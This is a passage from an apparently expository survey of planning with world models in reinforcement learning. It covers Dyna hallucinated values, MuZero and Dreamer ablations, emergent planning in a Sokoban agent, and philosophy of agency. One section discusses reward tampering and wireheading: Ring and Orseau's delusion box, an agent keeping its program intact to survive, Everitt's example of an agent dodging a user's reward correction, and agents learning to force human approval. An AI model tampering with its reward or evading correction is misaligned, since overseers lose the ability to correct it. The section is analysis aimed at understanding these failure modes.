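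Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) call such numbers hallucinated values in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. They tested the idea in BorderWorld, a 42-by-42 grid with a reward of 1 at the centre and a border the agent cannot enter. They deliberately gave the model a flaw that made it predict steps into the border, and they set every initial value to 1.

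One study compared five versions of Dyna. The three that could update the value of a real state towards that of an imagined one did badly. Their agents, when near the edge, moved towards the border instead of the goal, "chasing hallucinated value". The other two versions collected much more reward. They use a model that runs backwards, starting from a state the agent has visited and predicting what could have come before. They then update the value of the imagined earlier state towards that of the real one. A state that doesn't exist may still get a wrong value, but no real state is updated towards it.

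BorderWorld was built to show the problem, so Aminmansour and colleagues also tried three standard tasks with learned models and no deliberate flaw. In two of them, catching falling objects and crossing a grid with puddles, the three vulnerable versions did worse than the same learning rule without planning. In the third, balancing a pole, planning helped most versions. The results fit the explanation, but the versions also differ in how quickly they spread information about rewards, which could also have affected the results.

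Continuing to train the model helped some versions but did not remove the problem. A falsely high value at least draws the agent to the area, where it can collect data that correct the model, whereas a falsely low value keeps the agent away, much as Sutton's agent never found the new shortcut in its maze.

### Targets the agent cannot reach

Some planners generate possible future situations without imagining every step, choose one as a target and leave a lower-level policy to reach it. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the target is impossible.

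In one grid game used to test planning agents, the agent has to avoid lava, collect a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. Some generated targets can never occur, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others can occur in the game, but not from the current situation. For example, the agent cannot drop items, so once it has the sword, it cannot reach a target in which it has no sword. In one planner, Skipper, about 3% of the generated targets could never occur, and about 5% could not be reached from the current situation.

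These percentages are small, but a planner chooses among many targets and may select an impossible one because it seems to offer a shortcut. The planner LEAP is especially vulnerable because it chooses a chain of targets, and a single impossible target makes the chain useless.

Zhao and colleagues add a separate network that estimates D(s, g), the number of steps from state s to target g. After each real step from s to s′, it learns from the rule

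D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

D is 0 if the agent has reached the target and infinite if the episode has ended without reaching it. For an impossible target, D never becomes 0, so repeated updates keep raising the estimate. The network outputs a probability for each number of steps, and the planner rejects a target if the chance of reaching it in the available time is too low.

This works only if the network trains on impossible targets, which an agent would never see if it learned only from situations it had reached. Half of the training targets therefore come from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter directly from the generator. Zhao describes the network as a "firewall" in the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

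With this check, Skipper and LEAP chose fewer impossible targets and did better on new grids. The check also helped a Dyna agent, which used it to skip updates from next states it probably could not reach in one step, reducing hallucinated values. The tests used small grid games, chosen because the researchers could calculate exactly which targets were possible, so the results do not show how well the check would work with a video model.

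If a planner chooses an impossible target, its wrong belief about what it can reach has given it a wrong intermediate goal. Its final goal, to defeat the monster, is still correct. If the planner rejects the target, it can generate another or explore. After that, no habit remains unless its policy or value function has already learned from the mistake.

### How Dreamer 4 avoids optimistic predictions

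The safeguards described so far detect bad predictions or limit their effects. Dreamer 4 also tries to prevent two kinds of overly optimistic prediction during training. Its dynamics model learns only from an unselected sample of recordings, and the parts that predict frames have no access to the task (see the section on Dreamer).

Hafner and colleagues' training data for the policy show why the unselected sample matters. Half of the recorded sequences are ordinary, and in the other half a player completes one of the tasks. Suppose players who dig in a certain kind of place find iron in 10% of ordinary sequences. In the mixture, they find it in 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100% = 55% of sequences. A dynamics model trained on the mixture would predict iron more than five times too often, and a policy practising in that model would learn to dig in poor places. The policy can safely learn from the successes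 because in that phase it is being trained to copy what successful players did.

Hiding the task prevents a different mistake, which Hafner and colleagues call causal confusion. In the recordings, players who are about to mine iron are usually near some, so the task helps predict what will appear on the screen. In imagination it doesn't, because the agent receives the same task wherever it is. The parts added to the transformer to receive the task can still read the images and actions, which the policy and reward predictor need. The parts that predict the imagined world can't read the task, so the task affects that world only through the actions the policy chooses.

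Both safeguards protect the model's predictions of events, but they do not guarantee that the reward predictor is right about unusual imagined frames. Dreamer 4 therefore still relies on the penalty that keeps its policy close to recorded human behaviour. Hafner and colleagues also found that training the whole transformer during practice in imagination gives slightly better results. This training must still include the original prediction losses, or the model may lose its ability to predict frames and rewards.

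### Could an agent pursue its own reward signal?

Better predictions would reduce all the errors discussed so far, but another problem remains even if every prediction is correct. If an agent can interfere with the process that produces its reward, an accurate model will predict that doing so will lead to high reward. The debate about this problem is mostly theoretical.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine an ideal planning agent with a "delusion box", a program between the world and the agent's inputs. The agent can rewrite this program to choose what it observes. They ask which of four kinds of agent would use the box.

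| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Its reward signal | Yes, to set the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes, to make its inputs easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | No, because the box would hide the world |

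For the reinforcement learning agent, they give a condition. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, since it gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that the agent gets the full reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent uses the box once

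P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists when r̄ = 0.5, and about 91% sure when r̄ = 0.9.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's program. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive, because it must keep its program intact to go on receiving the maximum reward. Their agents are mathematical ideals that no computer could run, and the argument assumes that the agent has already learned about the box.

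An obvious response is to define the goal in terms of the world instead of the signal. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes scoring the state of the environment as the agent's model represents it. The agent then gains nothing by falsifying an observation, provided its model shows that the world has not changed. Hibbard accepts that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will have simpler and more serious problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The VizDoom controller shows the same dependence, since it performed well only in an inaccurate imagined world.

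In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues (2019) analyse a related proposal, which they trace to a 2007 paper by Schmidhuber. The agent judges every imagined future by its current reward function, even if that function would change along the way. At step k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ is the reward function at step t. The modified agent instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

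One example is a grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user in the grid corrects the function when the agent passes by. The agent can also change each item's reward by stepping on special tiles.

Suppose the current function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond in the goal area, and the agent can collect three rocks and two diamonds.

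| Imagined future | Reward the agent would receive | Reward by the current function |
|---|---|---|
| Change the diamond setting to +1 and collect everything | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Leave the settings alone and collect only rocks | 3 | 3 |

Unlike the standard agent, the modified agent does not change the setting, but it still pursues rocks. Whether it lets the user correct it depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and then collects diamonds, as the designers intended.

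The proposal assumes, among other things, that the reward function does not affect the rest of the world. If other agents could inspect the reward function, an agent might change it to show that it was willing to cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user really wants. If this agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible.

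The proposal also differs from using a learned reward predictor, as Dreamer and MuZero do. Such a predictor learns from the rewards the agent received. If the agent once stepped on the tile and received 5, the predictor could learn to expect 5 in that situation, and the agent would have a reason to step on the tile again. To follow the proposal, the agent would have to apply its current reward function directly to the imagined states.

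In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Steven Byrnes questions whether an agent that plans with a learned world model and learned estimates of reward and value would pursue the reward signal. The agent cannot consult the real reward function while planning, so it aims for whatever its estimates rate highly, which Byrnes calls its desires. A separate learning process adjusts these estimates when the actual reward differs from the predicted one. The planner might therefore pursue food or friendship rather than the reward signal, even though the whole system is built to increase reward.

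Byrnes gives a reason the reward signal may never become a goal. Suppose sweets bring a reward of 10, and the agent has learned to predict 10 whenever it is about to eat one. The prediction error is 10 − 10 = 0, so learning stops. If the agent later discovers that an internal signal always accompanies sweets, that signal gets no credit, because there is no remaining error. He thinks an agent could still come to value its reward signal, but more likely as one desire among many than as its only one.

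One commenter on the essay agreed that this may be true of reinforcement learning agents in general, but pointed out that people can build planners specifically to maximise future reward. Ring and Orseau's argument still applies to those planners.

Byrnes puts more weight on the danger in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), where he argues that continued learning makes an agent's desires match the reward function, including its mistakes, more and more closely. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the agent may eventually learn to force people to approve. Manipulating the reward signal is a special case of this.

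The two arguments are compatible. An agent may start out with other goals, for the reasons given in the earlier argument, and may then lose them, as in the later one, when it tries something new, gets more reward than it predicted, and learns from the error. Byrnes is writing about a future, brain-like AI, and neither essay tests the claim in a trained agent.

Developers could at some point stop updating the agent's desires but let its world model keep learning. The agent would then keep the goals it had at that moment, and those goals would depend on the order of its earlier experiences. It would also have to apply them to situations and ideas it had not encountered when it learned them. Byrnes does not think either choice solves the problem.

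## How much of an agent's success comes from imagining?

False predictions can mislead an agent only as far as it relies on them. Researchers measure that reliance by removing the planning or varying the amount of it, then comparing scores. They have studied MuZero especially closely because it uses the same tree search to choose moves, collect training data and produce the targets that its networks learn from. Other researchers have looked for planning in agents that have no explicit world model.

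### More search for a finished agent

After training MuZero to play Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let it search for up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. Its play kept improving with more search time. It matched AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules, when both had the same time per move, so errors in MuZero's learned model did not noticeably limit the search.

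In Atari games, extra search helped much less. MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per move. Its average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell a little in much longer searches. It still played well with a single simulation, which means following the policy network without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that by the end of training the policy network has already learned most of what it can from search.

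If the policy has learned to choose the actions that search would choose, an agent that hardly needs to search may still owe its skill to earlier searches. A test on the game Ms. Pacman fits this explanation. The researchers trained a network the same size as MuZero's, for the same amount of time, without search. They used Q-learning, a model-free method that learns the value of each action. The network learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. Because the test changed the training objective as well as removing search, it does not isolate the effect of search.

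In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero learned an effective policy even when it trained with only six simulations per move, too few to try each of the game's eight actions once. Training with more simulations led to much higher scores.

### Removing search from one job at a time

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the three jobs by training five versions of MuZero on eight tasks. Four were the games Ms. Pacman, Hero, 9×9 Go and Minipacman, a simplified Pacman with automatically generated mazes. The fifth was the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The other three were swinging up a simulated two-jointed pendulum (Acrobot) and making simulated bodies run (Cheetah) and stand up (Humanoid).

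The simplest version, One-Step, looks one step ahead to compute its training targets and acts from its policy alone. The other versions add a full search for one or more jobs. The table's scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

| Version | Full search for training targets | Full search for collecting data | Search in the final test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
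| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn + Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Using full search only during training raised the median from 46.7% to 90.3%, and also searching in the final test added the remaining 9.7 points. Search helps training by producing better targets and by leading the agent to play better moves, which take it to more useful situations to learn from. The 46.7% baseline, One-Step, still uses a model to look one step ahead, so it is not the score of an agent without any model.

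The medians hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Learn + Data | Learn | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3% | 91.9% | 109.4% |
| Minipacman | 96.8% | 67.6% | 104.9% |
| Cheetah | 94.8% | 88.8% | 75.7% |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5% | 46.0% | 57.7% |
| Sokoban | 88.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid | 87.7% | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5% | 48.8% | 34.5% |
| Acrobot | 32.6% | −0.1% | 27.7% |

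In Sokoban, the agent learned nothing useful unless a full search produced its training targets. In Acrobot, where rewards are rare, search-based targets were useless unless the agent also searched while collecting data. Search during the final test mattered most in Acrobot and Go. Without it, the Go agent's win rate against a program that plays at a strong amateur level fell from 72% to 40%.

Some of that loss may come from how the agents chose their actions. The versions without search drew actions at random from the policy's probabilities, while the full MuZero increasingly favoured the action visited most often during search.

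### Shallow trees, long searches and new mazes

Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth of the search tree, keeping the number of simulations the same, to test how far ahead the agent needs to search during training. In most tasks, depth made little difference to the learned policy. Two steps were enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees did better there. In Minipacman, deeper trees did worse. A two-step search can still account for distant rewards through the value function.

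The researchers gave fully trained agents up to 625 simulations per move on every task except Go. The usual amount of search scored 7.4 percentage points higher than no search, but with 625 simulations the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual amount. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the agent also received hidden information from the simulator, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

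Since an exact simulator helped so little, errors in the learned model cannot be the only limit on search. Hamrick and colleagues showed that the value function makes errors too, using breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the policy prior and then picks the one with the highest estimated value. Scores collapsed even with the exact simulator. The value function was probably least reliable for actions that the policy would rarely take, so a search that tries all of them tends to pick one whose value is overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

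Planning with a learned model helped very little in one test on new mazes, although planning might be expected to help most where an agent lacks experience. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. Search with the exact simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off well below those of an agent trained on the test mazes.

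Search in a new maze still depends on a policy and value function learned from the old mazes. Hamrick and colleagues note that if these do work in new situations, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model to generalise. They tested agents trained on a single task, mostly in predictable environments, so a model might contribute more when one agent has to handle many tasks.

### Why search works best near familiar actions

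He et al. found that MuZero's model is least accurate for actions the agent is unlikely to take, and they also tested how far this limits planning. They saved copies of each agent throughout training and used the model from one stage to predict the rewards that the policy from another stage would earn. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In pole balancing and spacecraft landing, early models made large errors when predicting the rewards of the better policies that the same agent learned later. If a model gives a good policy the wrong value, searching longer in that model will not help the agent find it.

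They then measured how well the trained agents could plan. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the value network from the search and estimated each new node's value with random rollouts in the model. They ran this search with the usual policy prior and with a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally promising.

| Task | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
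|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Some success, well below the exact model | Better than the policy alone |
| Landing a spacecraft | Complete failure | Better than the policy alone |
| Breakout | Complete failure | No better than the policy alone |

Even where planning with the prior beat the policy alone, the gain was small compared with the gain from planning in the exact model. In the pole task, the prior kept the search closer to the agent's usual actions, where the model's errors were smaller.

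This helps explain how an imperfect model can contribute so much during training. Each search only has to find a slightly better choice near the current policy. Training then moves the policy towards that choice, and the agent collects new data there, so the model becomes more accurate in the region the next search will cover. He et al. lean towards another explanation, that MuZero succeeds because its model gives the policy and value networks a richer representation. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations. Their planning test is also harder than normal play because it removes the value network. When the value network was kept, search did substantially better than the policy alone throughout training on all three tasks.

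Go is the main exception to the pattern that search matters more in training than in play. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that models help most where precise planning is needed, and in Go a single exact sequence of moves can decide a game.

More recent systems also benefit from imagination. Dreamer 4 benefited from practicing in imagination during training, although the finished agent never looks ahead. The web agents on WebArena-Lite benefited from using predicted results when choosing actions. These gains can't be compared directly with MuZero's because the agents differ too much.

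### Planning inside a model-free network

An agent without an explicit world model may still plan. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) that behaves as if it plans. It does very well at Sokoban, where a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, and it solves more levels when given extra time to compute before moving. However, learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

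In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a model-free agent. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose its actions. This definition does not require a separate world model.

The agent plays on an 8×8 board with four boxes and four targets. Its recurrent memory has the same grid layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. Before every move, the network updates this memory three times, and each update is called a tick.

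Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. The probes did far better when given the agent's memory than when given the board itself, so the memory contained information about the agent's future moves that a simple classifier could not get from the board.

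When the predictions are drawn on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and often several grow at once. In some examples, the network first forms a short route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the routes in its memory became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

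A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the agent's memory to see whether its behaviour would change. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the memory of squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that leads along it. A test succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the tests with random patterns of similar strength.

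| Route changed | Patterns added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied widely, but the difference was large in most cases. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the routes in its memory. The evidence that the network evaluates a plan before changing it is weaker, because it comes mainly from individual examples in which a better route replaces a bad one.

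The routes also appeared at about the same point in training as the benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues checked the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. The better their probes could read its future moves, the more extra levels it solved when it had to wait before acting.

A memory laid out like the board may make this kind of planning unusually easy to learn. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a version of Pacman, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment. They compare their agent with DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which corrects itself in its written reasoning. Such behaviour can appear without anyone building a planner. The next section considers one explanation, in which an agent learns "thought actions" that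 change only its internal state.

The Sokoban agent is a reason to be cautious about the comparisons earlier in this section. If a model-free agent can plan internally, its score does not measure how well an agent does without planning, and the gap between its score and a model-based agent's may understate what planning contributes.

### Must a general agent contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. This result challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world because the world is its own best model.

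In the theorem, a goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent may fail more often than the best possible agent, but only up to a limit δ:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance.

This must hold for every goal up to depth n. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ = 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

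The proof recovers the probabilities from the first action the agent takes when given each either-or goal. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the door then closes by itself. The agent must press the button ten times. It first steps left to bet that the door will open at most r times, or right to bet that it will open more than r times.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best first step |
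|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An observer who doesn't know how the button works sees an ideal agent switch from right to left at r = 7. This happens only if the button's success rate lies between about 65% and 74%. More presses narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete model of the environment, with an error of at most

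|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate. For the button, with δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.068 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. Even with δ = 0.9, it falls to 0.02 at the greater depth. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it keeps to the limit on very long goals.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

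The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Such an agent must identify the action most likely to work, but it makes the same choice whether two actions' chances of success are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from its policy. Agents with limited horizons may also have little information about very rare events.

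The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Sokoban violates the last assumption because a box pushed into a corner stays there, so the theorem does not cover the agent that Bush and colleagues studied. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

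*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes those last two requirements. For agents that choose at random, the proof only works if δ is below one half. Otherwise, an agent could flip a coin between the two bets about the door and always have at least half the best possible chance of success, without knowing anything about the button.

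The goals are also unusual. With ten presses, each either-or goal covers all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, which makes the required ability less extreme. But most of the agents in the preceding sections learned one task at a time, and a policy for one task may contain very little information about the environment. In the corridor, "go right in every cell" is one of only eight possible policies, so it carries at most three bits.

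Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". A general agent must acquire a world model, but model-free training could still produce one. If the trained policy meets the conditions of their theorem, it would contain the model implicitly.

Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem proves only that the information is there, not that the agent uses it to plan. In their procedure, an outside observer asks the questions and calculates the probabilities. An enormous lookup table listing a good action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions without imagining anything.

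## What would make an imagined rollout a piece of thinking?

Few people would say that a lookup table thinks, however good the actions it lists. A planner that tries out actions in a world model before taking them is a better candidate. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several accounts that count this as thinking, or at least as an important part of it. Each account sets a different condition, so an agent can meet one and fail another.

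### Craik's models and Dennett's creatures

In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) started from people's ability to predict events by thinking. An engineer translates the situation into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the result back into the world by building the bridge. The engineer does this instead of building one bridge after another to see which collapse.

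Machines could already make predictions in this way. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor combined the motions of pulleys and levers to reproduce the rise and fall of the sea. Craik called it a model because it had a similar "relation-structure" to the tide. It worked like the tide in the respects that mattered for the prediction, though it looked nothing like one. He suggested that the brain also models the world, using patterns of nerve activity instead of pulleys. MuZero's latent states can be a model in the same sense if they lead to the right values and rewards, even though they look nothing like a board.

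Similar structure is a weak condition, since a tide predictor meets it. In his best-known passage, Craik describes an organism with a "small-scale model" in its head of external reality and its own possible actions, which it uses to try out alternatives and decide which is best. This is a stronger condition, and a tide predictor doesn't meet it because it has no actions to try.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, placed the same ability in a series of increasingly capable designs. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and the badly designed ones die out. Skinnerian creatures (after the psychologist B. F. Skinner) try actions in the world and repeat the ones that bring reward. Popperian creatures reject some actions before trying them, which, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Unlike Skinnerian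 creatures, they don't have to perform the behaviour they are testing (Godfrey-Smith, 2018, *Towers and Trees*). Gregorian creatures (after the psychologist Richard Gregory) can also use tools from their culture, above all words.

A Popperian creature needs what Dennett calls an inner environment to reject actions in advance. This environment must usually favour the actions that would succeed in reality, though it need not be a replica of the world. There must also be an ordinary explanation of how the information got there. Training explains this for a learned world model, but it is harder to guarantee that the model favours the right actions. At its lowest temperature, Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom simulation failed Dennett's first condition because it favoured controllers that did badly in the real game.

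Dennett also describes a way to tell foresight from a fixed routine. Beavers and people both build dams, and foresight and routine may be hard to tell apart until something unusual happens. In a 1974 experiment, Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, and beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. An agent's response to new problems can likewise show whether it is working out consequences or following a routine.

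### Simulated movement and Hume's imagination

Germund Hesslow, of Lund University, argues that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, makes three assumptions about the brain:

- It can begin an action and suppress it before any movement occurs.
- Its sensory areas can become active without a stimulus, much as they do in perception.
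- A simulated action can produce a simulated perception of its likely result, which can prompt another simulated action.

Long chains of simulated actions and perceptions can form in this way, much like imagined rollouts. In one study that Hesslow reviews, playing a piece of music and imagining playing it activated the same areas of pianists' brains. In another, people wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side adapted just by imagining their pointing errors. The prism result resembles background planning, because imagined practice changed later behaviour. Hesslow concedes that there is little direct evidence for the third assumption.

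Hesslow requires the simulation to run on the same parts of the brain that control movement and perception, not on a separate simulator. Dreamer partly meets this condition. The same actor chooses its imagined and real actions, and training pushes its imagined latent states to resemble those that come from real images. But during imagination, a separate dynamics predictor replaces the encoder. This may not disqualify Dreamer, because Hesslow accepts that the brain's learned associations could be called an internal model, though he avoids the term because he thinks it seems to explain more than it does.

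The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends machine imagination by going back to David Hume, who held in the eighteenth century that ideas come from experience. Jerry Fodor, a critic of this view, listed mental operations he thought it could not explain, including forming an example of an abstract category, combining simple ideas into a new one such as a unicorn, and using simulated experience to make decisions in new situations. Hume had attributed them all to the imagination without explaining how it worked, which Fodor considered cheating.

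In *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, Buckner replies that neural networks are beginning to supply the missing explanation. Image generators can produce convincing pictures of people who do not exist and combine features they have learned separately. Networks can also generate sequences of events that never happened. An agent can learn from these sequences offline, as people may do when they dream, or use them to choose between options. Buckner's example is DeepMind's Imagination-Augmented Agents, which he considers close to Hume's solution.

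Critics object that such networks only do statistics. Buckner answers that one could equally describe everything the brain does as neurons firing, so the critics need to name something that brains can do and networks cannot. The next section covers John Searle's separate objection that simulating thought does not produce thought. Buckner's evidence is stronger for pictures than for decisions. An imagined plan has to work, not just look right like a picture of a winged horse, and world models tend to be least accurate in unfamiliar situations.

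### Can a planner act for reasons?

When people think about what to do, they usually end up acting for a reason. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that some artificial agents can also act for reasons. He starts with the more modest claim that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, he supports this claim by pointing out that such systems learn to exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs. The corridor agent does this when it walks through unrewarded cells to reach the far door.

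His argument about reasons concerns agents that also search forward through a model. Drawing on the account of it that Dung gives in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, one can set it out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent has goals, in the sense that it values some states more than others.
2. It represents which states would follow from its possible actions.
3. If an action would lead to a valued state, that fact counts in favour of the action, given the agent's goals.
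4. The agent uses its representations of such facts to choose what to do.
5. To act on the basis of facts that count in favour of an action is to act for a reason, so the agent acts for reasons.

In the corridor, the fact that going right leads to the larger prize is a reason to go right. The planning agent represents this fact and goes right because of it. A model-free agent may go right too, but it has stored only that "right" is worth 8.1 in cell 1, and has no information about the door. Butlin cautiously concludes that agents that search forward are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

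Other works also give models a central role. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the essential property of agency, natural or artificial, as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) treats model-based deliberation as the form of agency behind decisions in humans and sophisticated artificial systems.

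The conference abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* defines planning as using a model to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. This conflicts with the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that forming an intention ends deliberation and turns a person's attention from ends to means. The corridor agent chooses its end and its means together, since it compares a route to the side door worth 5 with a route to the far door worth 8.1.

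Dung makes the strongest reply to Butlin, arguing that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, which means choosing an action by combining its likely outcome with the value of that outcome. In habitual control, by contrast, the agent has learned a value for the action itself. Motor areas of the brain may also calculate the possible outcomes of a movement, in ways that a person can neither reflect on nor consciously experience. If calculating outcomes were enough, the resulting movements would count as intentional actions. Dung therefore thinks that the reasons for an action must belong to the agent as a whole.

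Dung proposes two abilities that would together be sufficient. The agent would need beliefs, which he understands as structured pieces of information that it can combine with different goals and revise in light of evidence. It would also need to recognise its reasons as reasons, and to endorse or reject them. He thinks some present or near-future model-based systems might have such beliefs.

MuZero is a weak candidate even for having beliefs, because rewards, values and policies shape its latent states and its planning transfers poorly to new rewards. Dreamer learns most of its model by predicting images, so it keeps information about the world more separate from its goals. But neither system has any way to examine its own reasons. A language agent can write about its reasons, though the reasons it writes may not be the ones that determined its action.

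Dung's reply shows that forward search falls well short of reflective human deliberation, but not that a planner has no reasons, because he leaves open whether an agent could own its reasons in some simpler way. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, proposes a less demanding kind of ownership, in which an agent comes to own the mechanism behind its actions by learning from the world. His example is a program that wanders through remembered episodes before it acts and strengthens the connections that led to success. He notes that the program contains no representation of reasons, so his account supports calling it an agent but does not support Butlin's further claim.

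### How people simulate

Imagined rollouts can also be judged by how closely they resemble human mental simulation. Hamrick (2019), in *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning*, finds close parallels between human simulation and the way artificial agents use world models. A mental model corresponds to a latent state together with a rule for how it changes. When people rotate an object in their minds to compare it with another, they are in effect choosing a sequence of imagined actions. Decision-time planning resembles deliberation, and background planning resembles mental practice, in which people imagine an action such as throwing a ball and later perform it better.

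Hamrick also lists differences between human simulation and the planners of 2019. Some human simulations are fast and precise, but others take several seconds, leave out details and get the physics wrong. People still seem to learn a lot from a few of them, while the planners needed many simulations in a mostly accurate model. People also combine knowledge from different tasks and levels of detail, whereas researchers usually trained a separate model for each task or small group of tasks. People can also imagine things far outside their experience, such as what would happen if the Earth were replaced by blueberries.

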